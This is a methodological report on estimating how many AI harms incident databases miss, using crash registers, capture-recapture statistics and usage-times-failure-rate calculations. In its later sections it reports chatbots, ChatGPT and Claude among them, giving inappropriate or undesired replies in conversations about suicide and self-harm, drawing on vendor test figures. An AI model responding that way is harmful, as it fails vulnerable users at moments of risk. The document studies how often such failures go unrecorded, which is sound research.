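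Companies can also comply with the order and still leave out crashes, because they have to report only those they know about. Robotaxis record a lot of data, and NHTSA considers their crashes generally well documented. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some cannot send crash data to their manufacturer. If the owner of such a car doesn't mention that driver assistance was on, the manufacturer may never learn that the crash was reportable. NHTSA therefore warns against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes.

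Tesla accounted for 2,308 of the just over 2,600 Level 2 reports. Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relays law professor Bryant Walker Smith's comment to Reuters that Tesla has more Level 2 cars on the road than its competitors and collects more crash data in real time. If an analyst sampled the Level 2 reports and found 6 percent of the crashes in the AIID, that figure would mostly reflect how well the AIID covers Tesla crashes.

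A crash register is also the wrong standard for checking how well a database covers failures that do not end in a crash. The order does not cover a car that runs a red light and hits nothing. When NHTSA investigated whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software broke traffic laws, it had 62 complaints that might be relevant, but only 14 crash reports under the order and four media reports.

The federal order requiring crash reports may not last, either. Engadget reported in late 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended repealing it. NHTSA kept the order, and the 2025 version runs for three years from 24 April 2025. Before that amendment, when the order was due to expire in April 2026, the agency had planned to make it permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*.

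### When the yardstick is incomplete

An incomplete reference register can still give an accurate estimate. Suppose that 1,000 crashes occurred and the reference register holds 800 of them. The database holds 48 of those 800, so the analyst estimates that it is 6 percent complete. Her estimate is correct if the database also holds 6 percent of the other 200 crashes, which is 12.

| The 200 crashes missing from the reference register | In the database | True completeness | Her estimate |
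|---|---|---|---|
| Much like the other 800 | 12 | 6% | 6% |
| Minor crashes that no journalist covered | 0 | 4.8% | 6% |
| Crashes that companies concealed and journalists exposed | 40 | 8.8% | 6% |

Her estimate is correct if crashes missing from the reference register are as likely to be in the database as crashes in the register. It is too high if the same crashes tend to be missing from both lists, and too low if crashes missing from one list tend to be in the other.

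For self-driving cars, the estimate is more likely to be too high. Regulators and journalists both notice serious crashes but may overlook a scraped bumper. The federal order also increases the overlap between the two lists, because it counts a media report as notice of a crash. A newspaper article can therefore put the same crash into the AIID and, by alerting the manufacturer, into the federal file.

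The analyst can test the reference register by searching it for the AIID's crashes that meet the legal thresholds. If five of 30 were missing, the register would have gaps, at least among crashes that reach the news. But this test cannot detect crashes missing from both lists.

### Which harms have a reference register

Vehicles are the best case because the law requires reports, the events are physical and a small number of companies run the robotaxi fleets. Medical devices are the next best. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. The agency also publishes a list of devices that use AI, so an analyst could search MAUDE for those products, sample the reports and look them up in the AIID. The analyst would still have to judge whether the AI contributed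 to each injury, since a scanner that uses AI can also injure a patient because of a loose cable. Hospitals and manufacturers are also known to underreport device failures, so MAUDE would be a less reliable benchmark than California's collision file.

Court records could serve as the fuller register for harms that occur in court, such as legal filings that cite cases a chatbot invented. Courts keep the filings and the judges' rulings on them, so a researcher could search the rulings for complaints about invented citations and check a sample against the AIID. This would estimate the AIID's completeness only for invented citations that a judge noticed and wrote about. Lawsuits over other harms are much less useful, because most people harmed by an AI system never sue.

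Most AI harms have no reference register. Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents from the AIID, but they had nothing comparable to California's file to check them against, because no regulator counts deepfakes and the people who make them are often anonymous. Police records could serve as a register of voice-cloning fraud only if they noted that the voice was cloned, and they would still miss the many victims who never go to the police. There is usually no official record when a hiring program wrongly rejects an applicant or a chatbot encourages a user to harm herself. The AIID's completeness for crashes is a poor guide to its completeness for harms like these.

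## Estimating missed incidents from the overlap between databases

For harms that have no reference register, an analyst can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. If the lists are independent and cover the same kind of incident, the smaller the proportion of incidents they share, the more are probably missing. Methods for making this estimate are called capture-recapture.

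The name comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches 100, tags them and puts them back. She later catches another 100 and finds tags on 20. A fifth of her second catch is tagged, so the 100 fish she tagged are probably about a fifth of the lake's population, which would be 500. Researchers have used the same reasoning to estimate the number of faults in a large piece of software and the number of academic articles on a topic, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018). In quality control, two inspectors can examine the same item, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes how to estimate the defect rate from the defects that only one of them found and those that both found. Asteroid surveys use repeat detections in a similar way.

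### Two lists and their overlap

Here is an invented example. For one kind of harm in one country and year, the AIID holds 120 incidents and the AIM holds 300 after the analyst has removed duplicates. Sixty incidents are in both. Half of the AIID's incidents are therefore in the AIM, which suggests that the AIM holds about half of all the incidents that occurred. If 300 is half, the total is 600. This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula:

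total = AIID × AIM ÷ both = 120 × 300 ÷ 60 = 600

The formula tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer if the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction reduces the problem by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

total = (121 × 301) ÷ 61 − 1 ≈ 596

The variance measures how far chance alone could move this estimate:

variance = (AIID + 1)(AIM + 1)(AIID − both)(AIM − both) ÷ [(both + 1)²(both + 2)]

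With these numbers, the variance of the estimate is about 2,273. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 48, and going 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate gives a 95 percent interval of about 503 to 690.

Together, the two lists contain 360 separate incidents (120 + 300 − 60), which makes them about 60 percent complete, with an interval of 52 to 72 percent. The AIID alone is about 20 percent complete and the AIM about 50 percent. Without the overlap, the two totals would have given only the ratio of the AIID's completeness to the AIM's.

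### What has to be true

The estimate of 596 depends on four assumptions: the population is closed, the matching is correct, the lists are independent, and at least one list is equally likely to include every incident.

A lake is closed if no fish arrive or leave between the two catches. For incidents, closure means that both lists could have recorded the same events, so the analyst has to apply the same definition, place and period to both. If 50 of the AIM's 300 entries were hazards that the AIID would never accept, they could not match any AIID entry, and removing them would cut the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from 600 to 500. Timing matters too, because incidents can take months to reach the AIID, whereas the AIM works from each day's news. An analyst who compared the lists in January for the year just ended would find many autumn incidents in the AIM alone and mistake this delay for evidence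 of missing incidents. She should therefore choose a period that ended at least a year ago.

Matching errors change the estimate directly. It rises from 600 to 750 if the analyst overlooks 12 of the 60 true matches, and falls to 500 if she wrongly matches 12 extra pairs. When *Whose Risks Count?* merged records from the AIID, the AIAAIC and the AIM, its instructions were to keep doubtful pairs separate, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but in capture-recapture every missed merge shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimated total.

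Software cannot yet do this matching without human supervision. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide whether two news reports describe the same incident, and tested it on reports that the AIID and the AIAAIC had already grouped. Only about half of the pairs it linked described the same incident. To group the reports, the team added a report to a group only if the model linked it to every report already there. This strict rule compensated for many of the errors but still produced 476 groups from 351 incidents. A looser rule they had tried earlier put more than 260,000 reports into a single group.

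The calculation needs equal capture probability in only one list. If the AIM had a 50 percent chance of catching each incident, about half of the AIID's incidents would be in the AIM, however the AIID's contributors had chosen them. But neither list comes close to capturing all incidents with equal probability, and that also undermines the assumption of independence.

### When the same newspapers feed both lists

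Two lists are independent if an incident's presence in one does not change its chance of being in the other. The AI incident databases are almost certainly not independent. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined the AIM, the AIAAIC and a dataset from MIT, and observed that all three consist of incidents reported in public news media and collected in similar ways. A front-page story is therefore likely to appear in all three. The AIAAIC has also supplied incidents directly to the AIID.

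Two lists can be dependent even if neither copies from the other. For example, each list might have a 50 percent chance of including any of 200 widely publicized incidents and a 5 percent chance of including any of 800 little-publicized ones. Even if the lists are independent within each group, they are dependent overall, because an incident on one list is more likely to be widely publicized and therefore more likely to be on the other.

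| | In both lists | Only in the first | Only in the second | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 loud incidents | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 800 quiet incidents | 2 | 38 | 38 | 722 |
| All 1,000 | 52 | 88 | 88 | 772 |

Each list holds 140 incidents and they share 52, so the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 377 incidents instead of the true 1,000. The lists overlap this much because both tend to include loud incidents, and the analyst takes the overlap as a sign that few incidents are missing. If she could tell loud incidents from quiet ones, she could estimate each group separately and get the right answers, 200 and 800. But the estimate for quiet incidents would rest on two matches. With the same list sizes, one more match would lower it to about 533, and one fewer would raise it to 1,600.

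The odds ratio measures the strength of the dependence. In the original example, the AIM's 300 incidents include 60 that are in the AIID and 240 that are not, so the odds that an AIM incident is also in the AIID are 60 to 240, or 1 to 4. Among incidents that are not in the AIM, the AIID has 60 and lacks an unknown number. The odds ratio divides the odds in the first group by the odds in the second:

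odds ratio = (both ÷ only AIM) ÷ (only AIID ÷ missed)

Rearranging this gives the number that both lists missed:

missed = odds ratio × only AIID × only AIM ÷ both

If the lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and the formula gives 60 × 240 ÷ 60 = 240 missed incidents. Adding the 360 known incidents gives 600 again. For any other odds ratio, the estimated number of missed incidents is 240 times that ratio.

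| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Total | Completeness of both lists together | Completeness of the AIID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 480 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 240 | 600 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 720 | 1,080 | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 2,400 | 2,760 | 13% | 4% |
| 100 | 24,000 | 24,360 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

If the odds ratio is 3, the estimated total is 1,080, far outside the interval of 503 to 690. That interval accounts for chance but not for dependence between the databases, so quoting it alone would be misleading. An odds ratio of 3 is not extreme, since the example with loud and quiet incidents has a ratio of about 5 without any copying.

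An analyst can't calculate the odds ratio from two lists alone, because the calculation requires the number of incidents missing from both, which is what she is trying to estimate. But she can often guess whether the ratio is above or below 1. If shared news coverage pushes it above 1, the standard estimate is too low, so the true total is more than 600 and joint completeness is less than 60 percent. The ratio could be below 1 if the lists specialised. If one drew mainly on English-language papers and the other mainly on French ones, they would share few incidents even if they missed few between them.

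Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving no estimate when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. The same rule works for the odds ratio. An analyst who can argue that it lies between 1 and 10 has a useful range, but one who cannot rule out 200 should publish only the lower bound.

### Incidents that no newsroom could learn of

Suppose that, in the same country and year, a faulty hiring program also caused 50,000 people to lose a job offer without any of them suspecting it, and that the analyst's definition counts each lost offer as an incident. The AIID would still hold 120 incidents and the AIM 300, with 60 in both, so the estimate would still be 596, even though the two databases together would contain only about 0.7 percent of all incidents.

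These 50,000 incidents have zero capture probability in either list because no journalist could have found them. Capture-recapture estimates only the number of incidents that could have been captured, which for lists built from news means harm that could have become news. The true odds ratio in the formula would be about 209, but the lists would contain no evidence of it.

We can't use the overlap between databases to estimate how many incidents were out of reach of all of them, and searching the same sources more often doesn't help. For AI, the sources out of reach include companies' private files, such as the complaints and bug reports that McGregor calls incident analogues. *The Agent Incident Registry* points out that even in aviation, NASA warns that nobody can estimate the total frequency of events from the reports its voluntary scheme receives.

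Some incidents that made the news may be nearly as hard to capture. Zhang and colleagues collected 264,776 news reports of specific AI incidents, about two-thirds of them from a commercial archive of Chinese news. An incident that only a provincial Chinese outlet covered must have almost no chance of entering the AIID. A capture-recapture estimate from the AIID and the AIM should therefore have a narrow label, such as "incidents that the press these databases follow could have reported".

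### What a third list adds

With a third list, the analyst can measure some of the dependence between lists instead of guessing it. The AIAAIC is the obvious candidate, although its scope is wider. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), the AIAAIC covers job displacement, environmental damage and misleading marketing, among other things, and held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" in September 2024. The analyst would have to drop the issues and check the incidents against her own definition. MIT's AI Incident Tracker couldn't serve as another list because it relabels the AIID's own records.

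Suppose that 160 of the AIAAIC's incidents qualify. Matching all three lists sorts the incidents into eight groups, of which she can count seven.

| | In the AIAAIC | Not in the AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| In both the AIID and the AIM | 40 | 20 |
| Only in the AIID | 20 | 40 |
| Only in the AIM | 40 | 200 |
| In neither | 60 | ? |

All four counts in the AIAAIC column are known, so she can calculate the odds ratio between the AIID and the AIM for those incidents: (40 × 60) ÷ (20 × 40) = 3. If the same ratio holds for incidents outside the AIAAIC, then 3 × 40 × 200 ÷ 20 = 1,200 incidents are missing from all three lists. The lists hold 420 incidents, so the estimated total is 1,620 and their joint completeness is 26 percent. The estimate from the AIID and the AIM alone, which assumed they were independent, was about 600.

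Statisticians usually do this with a log-linear model, which builds up the logarithm of each group's expected count from separate terms:

log(expected count) = baseline + a term for each list + a term for each pair of lists + a term for all three

The pair terms represent dependence between two lists, such as the AIAAIC passing incidents to the AIID. The model has eight terms (one baseline, one for each list, one for each pair and one for all three lists), but there are only seven counts to estimate them from. The analyst therefore has to assume a value for one term, and by convention sets the term for all three lists to zero. This is the same as assuming that the odds ratio of 3 also applies to incidents outside the AIAAIC.

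No amount of data from these three lists can test that assumption. If the odds ratio outside the AIAAIC were 1, there would be 400 missing incidents, and if it were 6, there would be 2,400. All of these possibilities fit the seven counts perfectly. A fourth list would allow a term for each set of three lists, but the term for all four would then be untestable. Extra lists also can't account for incidents with zero capture probability if they all draw on the press.

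A third list also divides the incidents among more groups, leaving fewer in each. The variance of the logarithm of the missing count is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the seven counts, which is 0.197 here. Even if the assumption about the odds ratio is correct, the 95 percent interval runs from about 500 to 2,900 missing incidents. Analysts often narrow the interval by leaving out pair terms that don't seem to improve the fit. But models that fit the seven known groups about equally well can give very different estimates for the eighth, so analysts should publish the results from every model that fits.

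### Chao's lower bound

Another approach gives up on estimating the total and looks only for a floor. Suppose many equally thorough searches each had a chance of finding an incident. Let *f*₁ be the number of incidents found exactly once and *f*₂ the number found exactly twice. Chao's lower bound for the number never found is:

missed ≥ *f*₁² ÷ 2*f*₂

If most incidents were found only once, many others were probably never found. The bound holds even when some incidents are easier to find than others, because such differences can only make the true number of missed incidents larger than the formula's estimate. But it assumes that repeat finds are independent, and it is unreliable with two or three lists of very different sizes, such as the AIM and the AIID.

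The numbers of AIID incidents with one report and with two should not be used as *f*₁ and *f*₂, because the reports are not independent discoveries. Richards and colleagues counted 4,743 reports for 962 incidents, but one submitter often finds an incident, searches for more coverage and files several articles about it. A handful of submitters had filed hundreds of the reports.

The bound can change greatly when one person files several reports of the same incident. Suppose contributors independently discover 400 incidents once and another 100 twice. The lower bound on missed incidents is then 400² ÷ (2 × 100), or 800. If the people who discovered half of the 400 each attach a second article, 200 incidents have one report and 300 have two, and the bound falls to 67, although nobody has discovered anything new. Other filing habits can make the bound too high. If submitters tended to file either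 one article or five per incident, few incidents would have exactly two reports, and the "lower bound" could exceed the true number of missed incidents.

Counting the people who reported each incident would be only a little better. Contributors can see what is already in the database and have little reason to resubmit an incident they find there. To get usable data, the AIID would have to ask several teams to search the news without looking at the database or at one another's results.

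### What epidemiologists have learned

Epidemiologists have used capture-recapture for decades. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that estimate the cases missing from a cancer registry, tuberculosis in Portugal and the number of people with HIV. The lists are typically hospital records, laboratory results and official notifications of disease, and a case's presence on one list can be related to its presence on another. A laboratory that confirms a case of tuberculosis may also notify the health authority, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A patient who dies before treatment may appear in the death records but never in a clinic's, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

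The epidemiologist Kate Tilling put the central doubt in the title of a 2001 editorial, *Capture-recapture methods: useful or misleading?* Critics object that the key assumptions can't be tested and that a precise-looking interval hides this. Defenders reply that the uncorrected count is a worse estimate, because using it as the total assumes that no cases were missed. Both points are right. People generally agree that the databases miss many AI incidents, which justifies making an estimate, but the untestable assumptions are a reason to report it for a range of odds ratios.

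Ernest Hook and Ronald Regal, who developed many of the epidemiological applications, proposed a partial check in the 1990s. The analyst treats one list as the whole population, estimates its size from the incidents it shares with the other lists, and compares the estimate with its actual size. In the three-list example, the AIAAIC has 160 incidents, of which 60 are in the AIID, 80 are in the AIM and 40 are in both. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 60 × 80 ÷ 40 = 120, which is 25 percent too low. A shortfall like this indicates that the AIID and the AIM are positively dependent. An accurate estimate would be only weak evidence that they are independent, since incidents in the AIAAIC are probably easier to find than the rest.

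The true number of cases of a disease rarely becomes known later, so the clearest test of these estimates comes from outside medicine. In 1973 the statistician A. D. Carothers published an experiment on Edinburgh's 420 taxis. In one set of observations he recorded 283 different taxis, 142 of them once and 81 twice. Chao's bound, which Anne Chao devised later, gives 142² ÷ 162, or about 124 unseen taxis, for a total of about 407. This is close to the true number and slightly low, as expected of a lower bound. But the taxis all drove on public streets where an observer could see them, while some AI incidents are hidden from outside observers. A report of an AI incident can also prompt people to look for it again, whereas seeing a taxi did not.

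Counts of people who die trying to cross the Mediterranean are a closer parallel, because they also depend on news reports and other scattered sources. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a latent class model, which assumes that incidents belong to a few hidden types, each with its own chance of reaching each source. This is like the loud-and-quiet example, except that each incident's type is unknown and has to be inferred. The paper estimates that the International Organization for Migration's records contain 53 to 72 percent of fatal incidents and 62 to 81 percent of deaths. The share is higher for deaths, perhaps because shipwrecks with many victims are harder to overlook.

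According to the paper, the main problem is that the records may omit some of the sources that reported an incident. If a newspaper and a coastguard both reported a shipwreck but the file lists only the newspaper, the overlap looks too small. The same could happen if someone treated newspapers and court filings within the AIID as separate lists, because an editor who has one good article has little reason to look for the lawsuit. The paper suggests checking every source for the incidents already recorded, and the AIID could do this for a random sample of its entries.

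### A first estimate for AI

No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents, but *Whose Risks Count?* has done much of the preparation for one. It screened out AIM entries that involved no actual harm, merged duplicates and arrived at 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The AIID and the AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the AIM supplied another 6,129 that neither of the others had. The only other number the calculation needs is how many of the 2,872 were also in the AIM. The result would depend heavily on this number, but the paper does not appear to give it.

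| Of the 2,872, also in the AIM | Missed, if independent | Joint completeness, if independent | Joint completeness, if the odds ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29,076 | 24% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 11,473 | 44% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 2,672 | 77% | 53% |

Zhang and colleagues grouped their news reports into 54,386 incidents, which provides a rough check on the estimates. The true number would be about 40,000 if their method split single incidents into several as often as it did in testing. Their criteria are looser and include some potential harms, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if an overlap of 2,000 gave an estimate of only 11,673 incidents in total, this much larger collection would be a good reason to suspect dependence between the lists.

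It would be better to start with a narrower question than all AI harm over a decade. A first study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one kind of harm, one country and a period that ended at least a year ago. A pilot search should show whether the lists share enough incidents, preferably several dozen.
2. Apply a single definition to all three lists, removing hazards, near misses, issues, composite stories and duplicates.
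3. Match the incidents. The AIID and the AIAAIC have only six data fields in common, according to Agarwal and Nene, and the useful ones are the title, description, date, developer and deployer. Two people should match a sample independently, and the study should give results under both a strict and a loose rule.
4. Trace where each entry came from. If the AIID has an incident only because the AIAAIC supplied it, the study should repeat the calculation without that match.
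5. Publish the seven counts, so that others can try different models, and report the total for odds ratios of 1, 3 and 10 as well as the one that the third list suggests.

Self-driving cars would make a good pilot study, because California's collision reports would let a researcher measure the odds ratio directly. She would look up each of the state's 793 collisions in both the AIID and the AIM. Suppose she found 20 in both, 15 only in the AIID, 60 only in the AIM and 698 in neither. The odds ratio would be (20 × 698) ÷ (15 × 60), or about 16. If she had assumed the two databases were independent, she would have estimated that 45 collisions were missing from both instead of 698. The ratio for deepfakes or chatbot harms could be quite different, but a measured value for one kind of incident would give analysts a better starting point than assuming a ratio of 1.

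## Estimating the total from use and failure rates

Capture-recapture cannot count harms that no journalist could have found. An analyst can estimate some of these by starting from how much people use an AI system. She multiplies the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred (the exposure) by the share that ended badly (the failure rate). She then compares the product with the register:

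completeness = incidents in the register ÷ (exposure × failure rate)

Suppose a benefits agency makes 2 million automated decisions a year. Auditors recheck 1,000 of them, picked at random, and find 30 wrong. That is 3 percent, so about 60,000 of the year's decisions were probably wrong, with a Wilson interval of about 42,000 to 85,000. This total includes mistakes that claimants never noticed. If the agency's complaints file contains 1,200 wrong decisions, the file is about 2 percent complete.

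The sample has to be random. If the auditors had rechecked only decisions that looked suspicious, they might have found 300 wrong and put the total at 600,000.

For chatbots, estimating exposure can take a single multiplication. The Decoder multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users by OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of them show signs of suicidal intent, which gives 1.2 million people at risk each week. To estimate how often the chatbot responded badly, an analyst also needs a failure rate.

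### Rebuilding the self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues made the full calculation for their question about how often chatbots mishandle US users' conversations about suicide and self-harm. No source counts these conversations, so they combined several partial ones:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18 percent were in the United States.
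2. **Other chatbots.** OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main generative AI services fell from about 75 to 60 percent over the period. Dividing ChatGPT's US users by this share gives an estimate for all chatbots. For January 2024, 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 is about 34 million. By December 2025 the estimate was 243 million.
3. **Conversations at risk.** The 0.15 percent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and refers to users who show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is about 51,000 US users a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. Counting one conversation per user per week gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
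4. **Poor responses.** Mengesha and colleagues assumed that chatbots gave undesired responses in 60 percent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, as OpenAI changed its default model.

For 2024, 60 percent of 4 million is 2.4 million. For 2025 the calculation has to go month by month, because the failure rate changed. Drawing a straight line between the user numbers for January and December roughly reproduces the published result:

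| 2025 | At-risk conversations | Assumed failure rate | Poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.5 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
| August and September | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| Whole year | 12.4 million | 34% | 4.2 million |

Mengesha and colleagues put the totals at about 12 million and 4 million. Nearly four-fifths of the poor responses fall in the first seven months, so the result depends mostly on the 60 percent figure.

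### Six people and 4 million conversations

The AIID's six individual cases for 2025 are 0.00015 percent of the 4 million, and the AIM's three are half that. Counting the AIID's composite entries would raise its share to between 0.25 and 2.8 percent.

The higher range is not a better estimate, because one of the two large composites is based on an OpenAI statement that appears to be the same disclosure that supplied the 0.15 percent figure. An analyst who counted that statement would partly be dividing OpenAI's estimate by itself.

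Most of the gap between six and 4 million arises because the two figures count different things. The six cases concern people who died, hurt themselves or became suicidal. The 4 million are conversations in which a reply fell short, and most of them presumably led to no injury. A user might ignore a bad reply or call a friend instead, and another might come to harm even after a faultless reply. The 0.00015 percent therefore measures how completely the AIID records poor replies, which its contributors have never tried to collect.

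Estimating completeness for injuries also requires the chance that a poor response contributes to an injury, which nobody appears to have measured. If it were one in 10,000, there would have been 400 injuries in 2025, and the AIID, with six cases, would be 1.5 percent complete. At one in 100,000, there would have been 40 injuries, and the AIID would be 15 percent complete. At one in a million, there would have been four injuries, fewer than the AIID already holds.

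Lawsuits are closer to what the registers count, because they allege that a particular person was harmed. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported that a court had combined a number of cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. These suits would provide a second list of alleged injuries, but they would not show what share of poor responses leads to injury.

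### Testing the assumptions

The failure rate is the weakest input. The assumed rates of 20 and 8 percent are close to those OpenAI published for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its August version of GPT-5 failed to behave as intended in 23 percent of them, and its October version in 9 percent. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Applying such rates to ordinary conversations repeats the mistake of the auditors who checked only suspicious decisions. The estimate of 4 million is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a wide margin.

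Anthropic's results show how much the estimate can depend on the choice of test. Claude Opus 4.1 responded inappropriately to 2.8 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer test conversations it did so 44 percent of the time. When Anthropic had the model continue real conversations, some of which older models had already handled badly, the figure was 64 percent. Multiplied by 12 million conversations, these rates would give about 340,000, 5.3 million and 7.7 million inappropriate responses.

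OpenAI's tests also give different results. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a separate test of conversations about self-harm intent, on which the August and October versions of GPT-5 both scored 89.3 percent. That test checks only whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules on disallowed content, a less demanding standard than behaving as intended. An analyst who used it would have assumed a failure rate of about 11 percent for both versions and seen no improvement.

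The same document refers to the "extremely low prevalence" of undesired responses in sensitive situations. The prevalence may be low only because such situations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Even if ChatGPT mishandled 60 percent of those, poor replies would follow only 0.03 percent of all messages.

The assumed change over time has more support. A fall from 20 to 8 percent is a 60 percent reduction, close to the 65 percent that OpenAI estimated for real use. But OpenAI judged its own product by its own definition of a good reply, and outsiders cannot check the result. The definition also leaves room for judgement. Clinicians who rated the same responses in OpenAI's mental health tests agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

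The 0.15 percent figure is also uncertain. OpenAI admits that finding a useful share of the genuine cases means accepting some false positives. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users showed signs of suicidal intent. A detector that found 800 of them and wrongly flagged 700 of the other 999,000 would give a rate of 0.15 percent, when the true rate was 0.10 percent. On the other hand, the 0.15 percent covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while Mengesha and colleagues asked about anyone seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which is a larger group.

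They also applied OpenAI's rate to every other chatbot, because Google had published no equivalent for Gemini, the second most popular. If ChatGPT accounted for 60 percent of use and the rate elsewhere were twice as high, there would be 40 percent more at-risk conversations than they estimated. If the rate elsewhere were half as high, there would be 20 percent fewer. Companion apps such as Character.AI, which had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, might well have a different rate from ChatGPT, since they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever users tell them.

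This count can understate or overstate the number of conversations. Someone who has five such conversations in a week counts once, while a single conversation that runs over three weeks counts three times. The total is also much larger than the number of people involved. If each affected user showed signs in six different weeks of 2025, the 12 million conversations would come from 2 million people.

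The table shows the effect of these doubts by changing two inputs at once. It gives the number of poor responses in 2025 for three values of each.

| Weekly users showing signs | At-risk conversations | 1% go badly | 10% go badly | 33% go badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075% | 6 million | 60,000 | 600,000 | 2 million |
| 0.15% | 12 million | 120,000 | 1.2 million | 4 million |
| 0.30% | 24 million | 240,000 | 2.4 million | 8 million |

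The largest total is 133 times the smallest. Mengesha and colleagues gave a range of 2 to 8 million, which allows for an error of about a factor of two either way. That range seems too narrow given where the failure rates came from.

Even so, the AIID's six cases are never more than 0.01 percent of the total. They would make up 1 percent only if there had been just 600 poor responses all year, or one in every 20,000 at-risk conversations. The best single-message result that Anthropic reported, 99.3 percent, still leaves about one failure in 140. The registers almost certainly miss nearly all of the poor responses, although the estimate of 0.00015 percent could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

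The composite entries fail the same test. Including them could raise the AIID's harm count for 2025 to as high as 110,025. If there were only 60,000 poor responses, the count would be 183 percent complete.

### Where the calculation failed

Mengesha and colleagues tried the same approach on other harms. It worked best for self-driving cars. The federal crash file held 537 relevant incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. Part of the drop may be due to the June 2025 rule change, which removed some minor crashes from the file.

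These rates can't be used to check whether the crash file is complete, because multiplying 187 million miles by 5.4 incidents per million gives back only the roughly 1,000 incidents that companies reported. Measuring a register's completeness requires a failure rate from a source outside the register.

For wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match, the exposure should be the number of police searches. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 by April 2023, but state and local police make most of the searches and nobody compiles their totals. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the share of places whose police use the technology. It was 20 percent of 268 sampled cities in 2020, and they projected 20 to 41 percent for 2024. This is a weak proxy, because a city that runs ten searches a year counts the same as one that runs 10,000. They also had no failure rate. The American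 Civil Liberties Union had documented only two wrongful arrests a year, all of which had reached the courts or the press. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not support an estimate.

Cyberattacks on large financial firms were even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many attacks fail. The data came from Verizon, a telecoms company that compiles an annual report on security breaches. In the later of the two years studied, about 96 percent of the recorded incidents at large financial firms were confirmed breaches. Firms probably deal with unsuccessful attacks themselves and call in outside investigators only after a breach, so the share of all attacks that succeed is probably lower. Verizon's count for large firms also fell from 117 to 50 while the count for the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and for most of the breaches the size of the firm was unknown.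 None of the sources separated attacks that used AI from those that did not, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that practically all sophisticated attacks used it.

For investment scams that use deepfakes, they estimated the total by scaling up complaints instead. The FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Older surveys of fraud victims suggest that only 4.8 percent complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 gives 1.24 million victims. The AIID had 21 matching entries, or 0.0017 percent of that total if each entry covered one victim. But only 4,400 investment fraud complaints mentioned AI. Scaling up only those complaints gives about 92,000 victims and a completeness of 0.023 percent, nearly 14 times as high.

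They also could not find the exposure, the number of scam attempts. The number of American adults online is available, at about 249 million, but it has barely changed since 2023, so an analyst who used it as the exposure would see almost no growth even if criminals sent ten times as many fake videos.

Mengesha and colleagues' method assumes that risk builds up through recorded use. They note that this assumption is a problem for deliberate harm in general, because "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported."

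### What companies would need to publish

The method suits harms that occur in a system that is already logged, are common enough to appear in a sample, and can be recognised by a reviewer from the record. Bad chatbot replies and wrong benefits decisions meet these conditions. Harms from facial recognition searches would too if police forces logged the searches and followed up the arrests. Rare catastrophes do not meet them, because even a very large sample would probably contain none.

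Chatbot companies have conversation logs but seldom publish usable figures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The share of safe responses could have risen from 60 to 90 percent, leaving a 10 percent failure rate, or from 20 to 30 percent, leaving a 70 percent failure rate.

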